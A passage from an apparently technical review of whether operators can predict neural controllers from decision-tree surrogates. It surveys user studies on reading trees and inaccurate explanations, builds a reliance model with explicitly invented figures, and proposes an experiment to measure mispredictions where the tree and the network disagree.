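These were linear formulas for costs and prices, but the argument also applies to trees that describe controllers. If a network achieves a higher return than any four-leaf tree could, a four-leaf surrogate must differ from it in some states, and those states account for the entire difference in return. A pilot who studies the tree learns what a simple controller could have done, but the decisions that justify using a network are in the states where the two differ.

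## How well people can read a tree or a set of rules

Even a surrogate that matches its controller perfectly can mislead an operator who misreads it. The usual test of reading is *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what a model will do with a given input. Four user studies have tried this, or something close to it, with trees, rules and programs. In the studies that report accuracy, people mostly read small trees well. But none of the four asked people to use a tree to predict the behavior of a neural controller that the tree only imitates.

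### Students reading extracted trees

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The first model was a random forest that uses 384 features to classify patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. They extracted a tree with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves) and a much shorter rule list from this forest.

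The students answered five questions about each. One was whether the tree classifies otherwise healthy patients over 50 who take no medication as high risk. Another was which patients a stop-smoking programme should target, so the students had to find the part of the tree where smoking makes a difference. They could skip a question if they couldn't work it out in one to two minutes.

The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the list of rules, despite the tree's size (p = 0.02, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two formats were equally readable). One question required them to notice that only the first three rules in the list matter for patients who take arthritis medication. Only 65% did, whereas 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. Each branch of a tree shows conditions that the reader of a list has to remember. Part of the gap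 may come from the questions, because Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the possible answers to each format.

The second model was a cart-pole policy computed on a grid of states, without a neural network. The students answered three questions about it using a 15-node tree or a *decision set*, a collection of rules in no fixed order. Two questions were about symmetry, such as whether the action depends on the cart's position, which in theory it should not. The third was which action the policy takes in a given state. The students did about equally well with both formats.

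Bastani and colleagues scored all these answers against the tree or rules on the page, then checked whether the correct ones were also true of the original model. All the correct answers from the tree and the decision set were true of the model, but one of the rule list's four checkable answers about diabetes was not.

For a question about a group of patients, this check counted the forest's most common output for that group as the correct answer. If the forest rated 60% of patients over 41 as high risk, "high risk" would count as correct, although it would be wrong for the other 40%. An operator has to predict the controller's action in a single state, so matching the most common answer for a group is not enough.

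The same tree was also useful to a physician who had no deadline. One branch covers patients over 50 with high cholesterol and rates them as being at low risk of diabetes if they have any of several diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them must have seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor may have acted to reduce their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one.

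Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself behaved this way. A ranking of the most influential features would not have revealed it, because none of the features in that branch were in the top 40. This is good evidence that an expert can find a model's faults by reading a tree.

### Tracing a state by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 participants three cart-pole policies: a tree, a decision list (or rule list) and a small neural network. Participants traced five states through each policy and predicted its actions. To make the network manageable, the researchers replaced its weights with binary values and removed its nonlinear functions.

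Participants rated the tree and the list much more readable and usable than the network, and finished faster with both. When they later saw the network with its real weights, they consistently said they would have given up on it, even though it had no hidden layer.

Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many predictions were right, so a participant who quickly gave five wrong answers would count in the tree's favour. The tree and the list were also complete policies, with no separate controller that they could misdescribe.

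The 50 participants in *ReShap* (2026) read a tree extracted from a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's inputs are 16 numbered, unnamed features that a network computes from the screen. In the worked example, the tree gives action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0.00) is not above 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is not above 20.08.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path, but they learn nothing from it about ghosts or pellets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, turned the path into a prose explanation that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs.

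A path of the same length in ReShap's tree for LunarLander is far more informative, because the inputs are physical quantities. On this path, the craft fires its main engine when it is descending faster than 0.05, its rate of rotation is no more than 0.02, and it is descending faster than 0.1. A reader can see why this makes sense and could check each condition against an instrument.

Participants answered four questions about the Ms. Pac-Man tree, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000, but the printed tree begins with feature 13, and the values in its worked examples are all below 13. Unless readers were supposed to treat every missing feature as zero, they could not get past the tree's first test. The questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree. ReShap shows the answers,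 response times and trust ratings in charts but gives no accuracy rate in the text, so its claim that people can understand the tree has little support.

### One driving policy in four formats

The largest of the four studies is Tambwekar and Gombolay's *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024). They recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway.

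The car's exact policy was a tree with seven questions and eight leaves. The tree came from a collection of policies that online workers wrote for *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) by filling in the boxes of an empty tree.

Each participant received the policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a program of if-else statements, a paragraph generated from a template, or a version of that text with simpler wording and indentation. The study went as follows:

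1. Participants watched a one-minute video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish line.
2. They watched four clips of eight seconds each. After each one they chose the car's next actions from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence.
3. They made the same four predictions again, this time with the explanation.
4. They rated the explanation's usefulness and ease of use, their trust in it, their attitude to it and their intention to use it.

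The main score combines accuracy and confidence:

```
score = sum of (confidence × result) with the explanation
        − sum of (confidence × result) without it

result     = +1 if the prediction is right, −1 if it is wrong
confidence = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1
```

Suppose a participant gets two of the four predictions right in the first round, with a confidence of 0.6 throughout, and three right in the second, with a confidence of 0.8. The first round's sum is 0.6 × (2 − 2) = 0 and the second's is 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6, so the score is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6. Scores can range from −8 to 8. Subtracting the first round accounts for correct predictions that people could make without the explanation, because they already know how cars usually behave.

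The tree helped most. After adjustment for the first round, people with the tree got about 1.1 more predictions right, out of four, than those with the template text, and about 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. The combined score was 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program than with the simplified text.

Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, so an engineer who chose a format by these ratings would have chosen the one that helped participants least. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance. But among the comparisons they report, participants preferred text to the tree only in their ratings of usefulness. They found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and the format had no significant effect on trust.

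The more computing experience participants had, the better they did with the tree or the program relative to the simplified text. For people with little experience, the tree's advantage was smaller and may have disappeared. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so the size of this effect is uncertain. One participant said that the program made them "second guess" their first answer, and another said that the tree directed their attention to the most important other car.

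The video of the crash worsened participants' attitude to the system but did not affect their scores. Pilots and ship's officers would bring different habits to the task, including long practice with written procedures, and would have weeks to learn an unfamiliar format, whereas this study lasted 18 minutes on average.

### Answers about the tree and answers about the controller

The table shows what each study compared people's answers with.

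| Study | Readers | Format | Answers scored against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 46 machine-learning students | tree, rule list, decision set | the surrogate shown |
| Silva and colleagues | 15 people | tree, decision list, simplified network | no accuracy reported |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231 online workers | tree, program, two texts | the car, which follows the tree exactly |
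| *ReShap* | 50 people | tree | the surrogate shown |

None of these studies scored people's predictions against a separate neural network. Bastani and colleagues came closest, but they compared only the surrogate's answers, not the students', with the original model, which was not a neural network. Someone who read the tree or rules perfectly would get full marks in all these studies, but with a real surrogate they would still mispredict the controller in every state where the surrogate and the controller disagree. A high score on a reading test would not reveal these errors.

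### Larger trees are more faithful and harder to follow

An engineer who wants operators to predict the controller from a tree has to limit both the tree's disagreement with the controller and the operators' mistakes in reading the tree. A small tree often disagrees with the controller, but a large one gives operators more opportunities to make a mistake. In the invented example with the slanted boundary, each doubling of the leaves halves the tree's disagreement with the network but adds opportunities to misread the tree.

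Suppose a reader answers each question in the tree wrongly 2% of the time (also an invented figure). The last column gives the share of states in which the tree is right and the reader follows it correctly. It does not count the few cases in which two errors cancel out.

| Leaves | Questions per prediction | Tree matches network | Reader follows tree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 79.2% | 98.0% | 77.6% |
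| 4 | 2 | 89.6% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 94.8% | 94.1% | 89.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 97.4% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| 32 | 5 | 98.7% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| 64 | 6 | 99.3% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

The best tree here has 16 leaves. If the reader gets 5% of the questions wrong, the best tree has eight leaves, and the reader predicts correctly in about 81% of states. Beyond the best size, a more faithful tree makes the operator's predictions worse. The real error rate per question is unknown, and it probably rises with the size of the tree, because it is easier to follow the wrong branch in a crowded diagram.

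The user studies do not show which tree size is best, because none of them varied size while keeping everything else the same. The largest tree they give a size for has 16 leaves. Many of the surrogates with good fidelity or return are much bigger, such as the docking tree with 312 leaves and VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong. People in the studies could read small trees, but trees that small often describe a complex controller poorly, and nobody has tested whether people can read the larger ones.

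*ReShap* prints trees only to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. It does not state how often the printed tree for Ms. Pac-Man agrees with the network. Some of that tree's leaves are very reliable. In the leaf used in the worked example, the network chose action 7 in 75,899 of 76,141 recorded states. But even a full tree can be unfaithful. The one for a LunarLander network trained with a method called DQN matched that network in only 78.0% of states.

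ReShap also treats return as its main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. In the same LunarLander task, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs for each action) agreed with the network in 73.0% of states but earned nearly twice the network's return, while the tree earned less than half the network's return. The tree is still better for an operator who has to predict the network, although it would be wrong more than a fifth of the time.

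Removing some parts of a tree or rule list shortens it without changing any of its predictions. Silva and colleagues found that two questions in their full cart-pole tree led to the same action whichever way the reader answered. In their decision list for LunarLander, the earlier rules made many of the later ones unreachable.

Other simplifications can make a tree perform much worse. In one study, researchers trained soft trees, then kept only the most heavily weighted input in each question and made the answers yes or no. On cart-pole the tree's average return barely changed, from 500 to 499.5, but on LunarLander it fell from 97.9 to −88. If the soft tree had kept control of the lander while operators read the simplified tree, they would have read a description of very different behavior.

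Depth and leaf count also don't measure the number of variables. A tree with 15 questions might use the same three instruments repeatedly or 15 different ones, and the reader has to find a value for each instrument. Formulas take even more work. ReShap's linear formula for the Ms. Pac-Man network has 12 terms, so a reader may have to do 12 multiplications, add the results and round a figure such as 6.76 to action 7, while the tree's worked example takes three comparisons.

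A tree with thousands of leaves can still be easy to trace for any one state. If the tree is balanced, 4,096 leaves require only 12 questions. But a pilot who wants to know when the controller orders a descent would have to search the whole tree, because the *descend* leaves may be scattered throughout. At ten seconds per leaf, reading them all once would take more than 11 hours, and hardly anyone would remember the result. An operator can therefore use such a tree to justify a single decision after the fact, but not to get a general idea of how the controller behaves.

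Operators who learn a tree may have to relearn it when engineers extract a new one. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. Even with 20,000 samples for each question, only 67% of the questions in corresponding positions were identical.

### Reading against the clock

If a pilot has 20 seconds to act and each question in a tree takes three seconds, following four questions uses up 12 of those seconds, and the pilot still has to fly the aircraft. The diabetes study limited people to one to two minutes per question, which is three to six times as long as the pilot's entire encounter. Silva and colleagues and ReShap recorded how long people took but do not describe a deadline. Tambwekar and Gombolay let participants replay the introductory video as often as they liked. None of the studies gave people a second task to do at the same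 time.

Operators would mainly use a tree in training and later rely on memory. The four studies do not test how well people can use a tree from memory, since participants appear to have had the explanation in front of them while they answered. A more relevant experiment would teach operators the tree, take it away, and some days later ask them to predict what the controller will do in simulated encounters. A tree that people have to remember should probably be smaller than one they can consult.

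Evidence from people working with an AI system is mixed. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite work by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved people's situational awareness, or their grasp of what is going on around them. They also cite a study of neurologists suggesting that more explainable methods can disrupt expert decision-making. Experts already have their own way of reaching a decision, so even a correct explanation may slow them down if it follows different reasoning.

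### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers calculate readability from the model itself. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) extract a tree for each neuron in a network that describes how strongly the neuron responds in different states. They then measure the number of paths through the tree, the average path length, and the number of "cognitive chunks", meaning new symbols that the reader has to take in. They chose these measures because Lage and colleagues had found that people's response times and satisfaction were closely related to an explanation's size and number of chunks.

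Wang and colleagues compared six types of network in a simulated running task. One type, the neural circuit policy, averaged 3.9 paths and 2.7 chunks per neuron, while the others averaged 5.6 to 6.0 paths and 3.9 to 4.2 chunks. The neural circuit policy should therefore be easier to read, if findings about people reading sets of rules also apply to trees for single neurons. Even then, an operator would have to combine many such trees to predict one action.

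These counts do not measure fidelity. A tree with one leaf and no questions gets the best possible score for size, but it gives the same answer for every input. Size is therefore useful for comparing trees of similar fidelity but misleading on its own.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, which compares ways of imitating networks, also assesses readability without human readers. It uses a program's size and running time as substitutes for human effort. An engineer who uses such measures needs both, because running time reflects the work of tracing one state, while size reflects how much an operator would have to learn. For example, a computer makes only 12 comparisons to run a balanced tree with 4,096 leaves, but an operator would have a lot to learn.

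A language model could also replace human participants and answer thousands of forward-simulation questions in an afternoon, making it practical to compare trees of many sizes. But instead of using the tree, it might rely on assumptions about the task, like those GPT-4 made in the rescue mission when it was given no path. If such an assumption happened to be correct, the model would score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

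Asking the language model the same questions with and without the tree, as Tambwekar and Gombolay did with people, would reveal part of this problem. An engineer could also swap *climb* and *descend* in one leaf. If the language model's answers for that leaf stay the same, it isn't using the tree. A language model that passes both tests would still not be a good stand-in for a pilot, because it may be able to follow a tree far too large for a person to learn, and it doesn't have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

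## Whether users mispredict the controller where the surrogate is wrong

Someone who always gives the surrogate's answer predicts the controller correctly throughout the agreement region and wrongly throughout the divergence region. This is true by definition, so it needs no experiment. That person's accuracy equals the surrogate's fidelity, so with a 95% faithful tree they would get 95% of their predictions right.

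Real operators also use their own judgement. In the invented encounter with the intruder 800 feet above, the tree gives *climb*, but a pilot may see that *descend* is the better advice and correctly expect it from the network. How much harm the tree does depends on how often people follow it instead of such judgements, whether they notice that something is wrong, and how serious their errors are.

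### A model of reliance

The *reliance rate*, r, is the share of predictions in which a person simply gives the surrogate's answer. In the other predictions, the person decides without it. Let a be the person's unaided accuracy in the agreement region, d their unaided accuracy in the divergence region, and f the surrogate's fidelity. Then:

```
accuracy in the agreement region  = r + (1 − r) × a
accuracy in the divergence region = (1 − r) × d
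overall accuracy = f × [r + (1 − r) × a] + (1 − f) × (1 − r) × d
```

The table shows the result for a fidelity of 0.95, a reliance rate of 0.9, and unaided accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6.

| Region (invented data) | Share of states | Accuracy without the tree | Accuracy with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 70% | 97% |
| Divergence | 5% | 60% | 6% |
| Both | 100% | 69.5% | 92.5% |

A study that reported only overall accuracy would count this tree as a great success. In 1,000 predictions, it prevents about 257 errors in the agreement region and causes 27 in the divergence region. If all errors cost the same, the trade is clearly worth making. The tree does net harm only if an error in the divergence region costs more than 9.5 times as much as one elsewhere. The general formula for this threshold is:

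```
threshold = f × (1 − a) / ((1 − f) × d)
```

The reliance rate cancels out, because relying on the tree more often increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Raising fidelity from 80% to 99%, however, raises the threshold from 2 to 49.5. A more faithful tree shrinks the divergence region but leaves accuracy inside it at 6%. If operators respond to the higher fidelity by relying on the tree 99% of the time, accuracy there falls to 0.6%.

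The benefit also depends on how well operators already predict the controller. If they are equally accurate where the tree matches the controller and where it diverges, the tree improves their overall accuracy only if its fidelity is higher than their unaided accuracy. The tree in *ReShap* matched a LunarLander network in 78% of states, so an operator who is right 85% of the time would do worse by relying on a tree like it. For an expert who is right 95% of the time where the tree matches and 90% where it diverges, the threshold for a 95% faithful tree is barely above 1, so the tree does net harm if errors in the divergence region are even slightly more serious than errors elsewhere.

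The hypothetical tree discussed earlier had an overall fidelity of 95% but only 60% in critical states, which made up 2% of the time. With the same reliance rate and unaided accuracies as in the table, operators would correctly predict 66% of the controller's actions in critical states without the tree and 60.6% with it. The tree would therefore make their predictions worse in critical states, although it would improve them greatly overall. For this harm to outweigh the benefit, an error in a critical state would have to be about 210 times as harmful as one in any other state. That ratio is high but perhaps realistic if the critical error contributes to a collision and the other only puzzles the pilot for a moment.

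A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a wrong action, because the pilot may see the advisory in time and follow it. But hesitation can be dangerous too, as Julian and Kochenderfer found with VerticalCAS.

### Relying less where the tree is wrong

The model assumes that people rely on the tree equally often in the agreement and divergence regions. They may do better than the model predicts if something about the situation makes them suspicious, or worse if they rely on the tree most in unfamiliar situations. The table keeps the same fidelity and unaided accuracies but varies the reliance rate in each region. The threshold becomes 9.5 times the reliance rate in the agreement region, divided by the rate in the divergence region.

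| Reliance, agreement region | Reliance, divergence region | Accuracy, agreement region | Accuracy, divergence region | Overall accuracy | Cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 97% | 6% | 92.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 97% | 33% | 93.8% | 19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 97% | 54% | 94.9% | 85.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 88% | 3% | 83.8% | 6 |

Overall accuracy differs by less than three percentage points across the first three rows, but accuracy in the divergence region ranges from 6% to 54%. One can therefore hardly tell from an overall score whether people notice trouble.

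Other assumptions in the model are also open to doubt. People who reject the tree's answer may predict more accurately than they would unaided, because they have ruled out one action. If there were only two possible actions, this would leave one, but with the nine advisories of VerticalCAS it would leave eight. The model also leaves out mistakes in reading the tree, and it assumes that people who set the tree aside predict as well as if they had never seen it.

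### Explanations that point to the wrong place

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on inaccurate explanations. Its 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, predicted whether an AI would assign a curve to class A or class B. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak 30 points wide added somewhere along it for class A or a valley of the same width for class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily pick out the added one by eye.

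Coloured highlighting marked the part of the curve that the AI was supposedly using. There was actually no AI, and the researchers set the answers themselves, which let them control exactly how accurate the highlighting was. For one group, they centred it on the added peak or valley. For the other three, they moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. The highlighting didn't show which class to choose, so participants still had to learn that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The results below include only the last 20.

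| Overlap with the right place | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

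Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, partly because participants' accuracy fell no further between 70% and 55%. Their test ruled out a further drop of ten percentage points. But a drop that large from 54.4% would have put participants well below chance, so accuracy may have levelled off only because they were already close to guessing. The two earlier drops were similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which would also fit a steady decline.

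Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully accurate highlighting, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlighting therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

The experiment used highlighted curves, which differ from decision trees. Highlighting contains no answer to copy, so nobody could rely on it in the sense of the model above. The researchers also misplaced the highlighting by the same proportion on every curve that a group saw, while a tree with 95% fidelity gives exactly the right action in 19 states out of 20 and a wrong one in the other. An overlap of 85% is therefore not comparable to a fidelity of 85%, and the results can't be used to estimate how people would do in a tree's divergence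 region. Every group saw highlighting, so it remains unclear whether poor highlighting was worse than none.

Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that such explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Cabitza and colleagues found something similar with logic puzzles. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who received incorrect explanations were worse at classifying architectural styles, both while working with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone.

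All three experiments measured how well people did the task, not how well they predicted the AI. The last one still casts doubt on the assumption that a false explanation doesn't affect people's own judgement. If a tree impairs judgement in the same way, a pilot who has memorised it could be right less than 60% of the time in the divergence region, even when not relying on it.

### Whether people notice that something is wrong

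Participants in the highlighting experiment were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully accurate highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, though most participants at both levels predicted little better than guessing. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully accurate, and even then mainly among those who predicted well.

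A much smaller study used real surrogates. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. An ensemble of 100 decision trees had chosen the songs. Two groups saw a sample of these trees. A third saw a single tree fitted to the ensemble's outputs, and a fourth saw a fitted tree with only one question.

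Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation *sound* to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. A surrogate tree can look complete because it gives an output for every state, yet be unsound where it diverges from the controller.

Some people in the one-question group became suspicious. One, whose explanations kept citing loudness, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." The three lowest trust ratings in the study came from this group of four. But they distrusted the explanation because it looked too simple, and they had no record of failed predictions to go by. A tree with several sensible questions and 95% fidelity would probably not arouse the same suspicion.

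They also couldn't identify what was wrong. Across the study, people's ratings of their explanations' accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The one-question group rated their explanations as incomplete, although the researchers had made them as complete as any in the study.

Most of the five people who saw the single fitted tree scored among the lowest for understanding. Kulesza and colleagues scored what participants said about the recommender and counted it as a mistake to describe its reasoning as one path through one tree, so anyone who took the surrogate literally lost points. This does not quite show that a surrogate misleads its readers, because the group also received less information about other parts of the system than the best-scoring group, and nobody had to predict a recommendation.

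High fidelity doesn't prevent misplaced trust either. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students whether they would deploy a model that advises judges on bail. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model's actual rules, which used race and gender, said yes. Other students saw one of two rule-based explanations that left out race and gender but matched the model's outputs 97.3% and 98.2% of the time. Of these students, 70% and 88%, respectively, said yes. Each group had only about ten students, and the study measured their trust, not their ability to predict the model.

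### Reading more into a tree than it contains

Operators may also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of a disease from seven measurements, including glucose and body mass index. About half the participants received explanations of a decision tree, and the rest received explanations of a logistic regression. All the explanations were true of their models, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

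Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a bar chart of how important each measurement is, a chart of how the result changes with two measurements, and a sentence describing a change that would lower the predicted risk. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true or false.

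For statements that people could judge as true or false from the explanation, accuracy was 50% with the model itself, 53% with the sentence, 68% with the bar chart and 85% with the two-measurement chart. For the other statements, where the correct answer was "cannot infer", the highest accuracy was 39%, with the sentence, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three answers. Some people may have avoided "cannot infer" because it seemed like giving up. But those who wrongly answered true or false were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", which suggests that many were really mistaken. People with explanations of the decision tree were less likely to recognise when they could not tell than people with explanations of the logistic regression.

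The invented tree doesn't test how far above the intruder is. A pilot might conclude that the network ignores this too, though the tree doesn't show whether it does. That pilot would then have no reason to doubt the tree when the intruder is 800 feet above. If Xuan and colleagues' results carry over to surrogates, many pilots would make this mistake with confidence. Training that mainly showed them single paths could also mislead them. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of individual outputs.

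### When a rough description is better than none

In the reliance model, a tree helps most when operators predict the controller badly without it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that unaided accuracy can vary widely. They studied 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, without any explanation. Participants practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback, and then took a test without feedback.

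Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it used a concept that comes readily to mind, the concept formed a single idea, and the algorithm applied it much as a person would. People's predictions were 85% accurate on average for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% accurate for the others (guessing would give 50%). Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict how a machine-learning model would rank posts by toxicity, but not how an algorithm would rank them by the proportion of commas in their punctuation.

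A neural controller may therefore be fairly predictable without a surrogate if it follows an idea that operators already understand, such as avoiding the intruder's altitude at closest approach. A small tree would then add little. If the controller follows no familiar idea, operators may do little better than guess at first, and even a tree with modest fidelity would be a large improvement. The 85% and 54% figures shouldn't be applied directly to controllers, though, because the test compared posts from near the top and bottom of each ranking, which makes predictions easier.

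The study also suggests that people find it hard to discover a rule but easy to apply one. Only 11% of participants described the algorithm exactly or nearly exactly. Those with an exact description were right 97.5% of the time and those with a nearly exact one 90% of the time, while those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. An operator who is given a surrogate doesn't have to discover a rule, which is probably the best argument for providing a surrogate even if it is imperfect.

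Some wrong rules also worked well. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used likes, reposts and views. Under the algorithm that ranked posts by likes, a person who went by replies or reposts would have answered correctly for every pair. Such a rule is good enough as long as the quantity it uses rises and falls with the one the algorithm uses. But during that time practice can't reveal that the rule is wrong. The rule may then fail without warning when the two quantities stop moving together, as happened with the two vertical positions in Pong.

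Kulesza and colleagues' study provides some further support for rough descriptions. The group with the one-question tree had the second-highest average score for understanding, and its members found the explanations well worth the effort. The group also received the fullest account of how the system worked overall, which probably helped more than the tree did. People who saw the real trees expressed about twice as much uncertainty and asked for more details. Most groups had four people, so these differences are only suggestive.

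### What experience can correct

Operators might learn from experience where a tree is wrong, because it makes the same error every time the same state occurs. This should be easier than learning from the misplaced highlighting, which the researchers had moved left or right at random, so no consistent correction was possible.

Remembering a single exception could help a pilot predict the network much better. Suppose, as before, that the invented network follows the short program when 20 seconds are left. The tree gives *climb* whenever the intruder is above and the aircraft is climbing faster than 1,000 feet per minute. If all altitudes and climb rates in that range are equally common, the tree is wrong in about 42% of cases. A pilot who has learned to expect *descend* when the intruder is more than 600 feet above would be wrong in about 13%.

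The pilot has to encounter the exception to learn it. In the hypothetical tree with 60% fidelity in critical states, critical disagreements make up 0.8% of the time. If practice consisted of 20 independent states from normal operation, 85% of pilots would not see a single critical disagreement, and 36% would not see a disagreement of any kind, even though disagreements occur 5% of the time. Operators therefore learn from experience where the tree is wrong mainly in situations where disagreements are common, and an operator who has gone months without a surprise may come to rely on the tree more.

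People also have to draw the right lesson from a surprise. In Popowski and colleagues' study, more than 50 participants reported changing their rule after mistakes in practice. Many kept adding features without deciding how to combine them, so their rules became too vague to predict with or disprove. One participant first guessed that the algorithm ranked news above opinion. This was nearly right, because the algorithm ranked factual posts first, but the researchers had added random errors. The participant abandoned the guess and had nothing to replace it with. In the invented example, an operator who abandoned the tree in the same way would fall from 92.5% overall accuracy to 69.5%.

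A pilot might instead put an unexpected *descend* down to a sensor error and keep believing the tree. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues that found a similar reaction among users of a system that predicted when office workers were available. These users often tried to fit contrary evidence into their existing idea of the system.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies scored people's predictions against a neural network separately in the agreement and divergence regions. They show that people can follow inaccurate explanations without noticing, but they don't provide a reliance rate. The 0.9 in the examples remains a guess, and so does the fall from 60% to 6%. An experiment to measure these figures could go as follows:

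1. Train a controller, extract a tree from it, and run the controller in a simulator. Record which states fall in each region and which are critical.
2. Divide the participants at random into three groups. One gets no tree. Another gets the tree as a description of the network. The last gets the same tree but predicts a system that the tree itself controls.
3. Let everyone practise on simulated encounters from normal operation, with feedback after each prediction.
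4. Test them without feedback on states from both regions, and ask how confident they are in each answer.
5. Score the first two groups against the network, separately for each region, and the last group against the tree. To calculate overall accuracy, weight the results by how often each state occurs in normal operation.

The group without a tree gives the two unaided accuracies. The group that predicts the tree's own actions has no reason to doubt the tree, so its errors show how often people misread it. Confidence ratings would show whether people with the tree at least feel less certain in the divergence region.

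Estimating the reliance rate takes some care, because people without the tree will sometimes give its answer by coincidence. If they do so in a share s of divergence states, and people with the tree do so in a share t, then, ignoring misreadings:

```
reliance rate in the divergence region = (t − s) / (1 − s)
```

For example, if 30% of answers match the tree's when users don't have it and 93% match when they do, the reliance rate is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9.

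The choice of test states largely determines how many people the experiment needs. A fall in accuracy as large as the one in the invented example could be detected with a few dozen predictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the researchers would need about 385 independent predictions per group in the divergence region. If each person predicted 40 states from normal operation, only two would be in that region on average, so each group would need more than 190 people. With 20 divergence states per person, about 20 people per group would be enough if their answers were independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so each group would need more.

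Seeing so many divergence states in a test might make people suspicious of the tree, even without feedback, and the results would then understate how much they rely on it in normal operation. The researchers could check for this by comparing answers to the first few divergence states with answers to later ones. They could also give some participants many more disagreements in the practice session than normal operation would produce, to find out how much experience people need before they can correct for the tree's errors.

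Measuring the effects of the errors would require participants to act on their predictions, for instance by starting a manoeuvre before the advisory appears, while the simulator records how close the two aircraft come. The participants should be pilots or ship's officers who predict from memory, so that the results apply to operators.

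## Finding the disagreements and showing them to the operator

To find a tree's errors before operators do, engineers can run the tree and the network on the same simulated states and list every difference. The list can have thousands of entries, so engineers also need a way to condense it into something operators can learn, or to show operators the relevant entry when it applies.

### Rules for the divergence region

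One approach is to fit another tree that predicts where the surrogate is wrong. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, do this for pairs of classifiers. Their method, DeltaXplainer, has four steps:

1. Combine the training records of both classifiers.
2. Run both classifiers on every record and label it "agree" or "differ".
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels, with a minimum number of records per leaf to keep the tree small.
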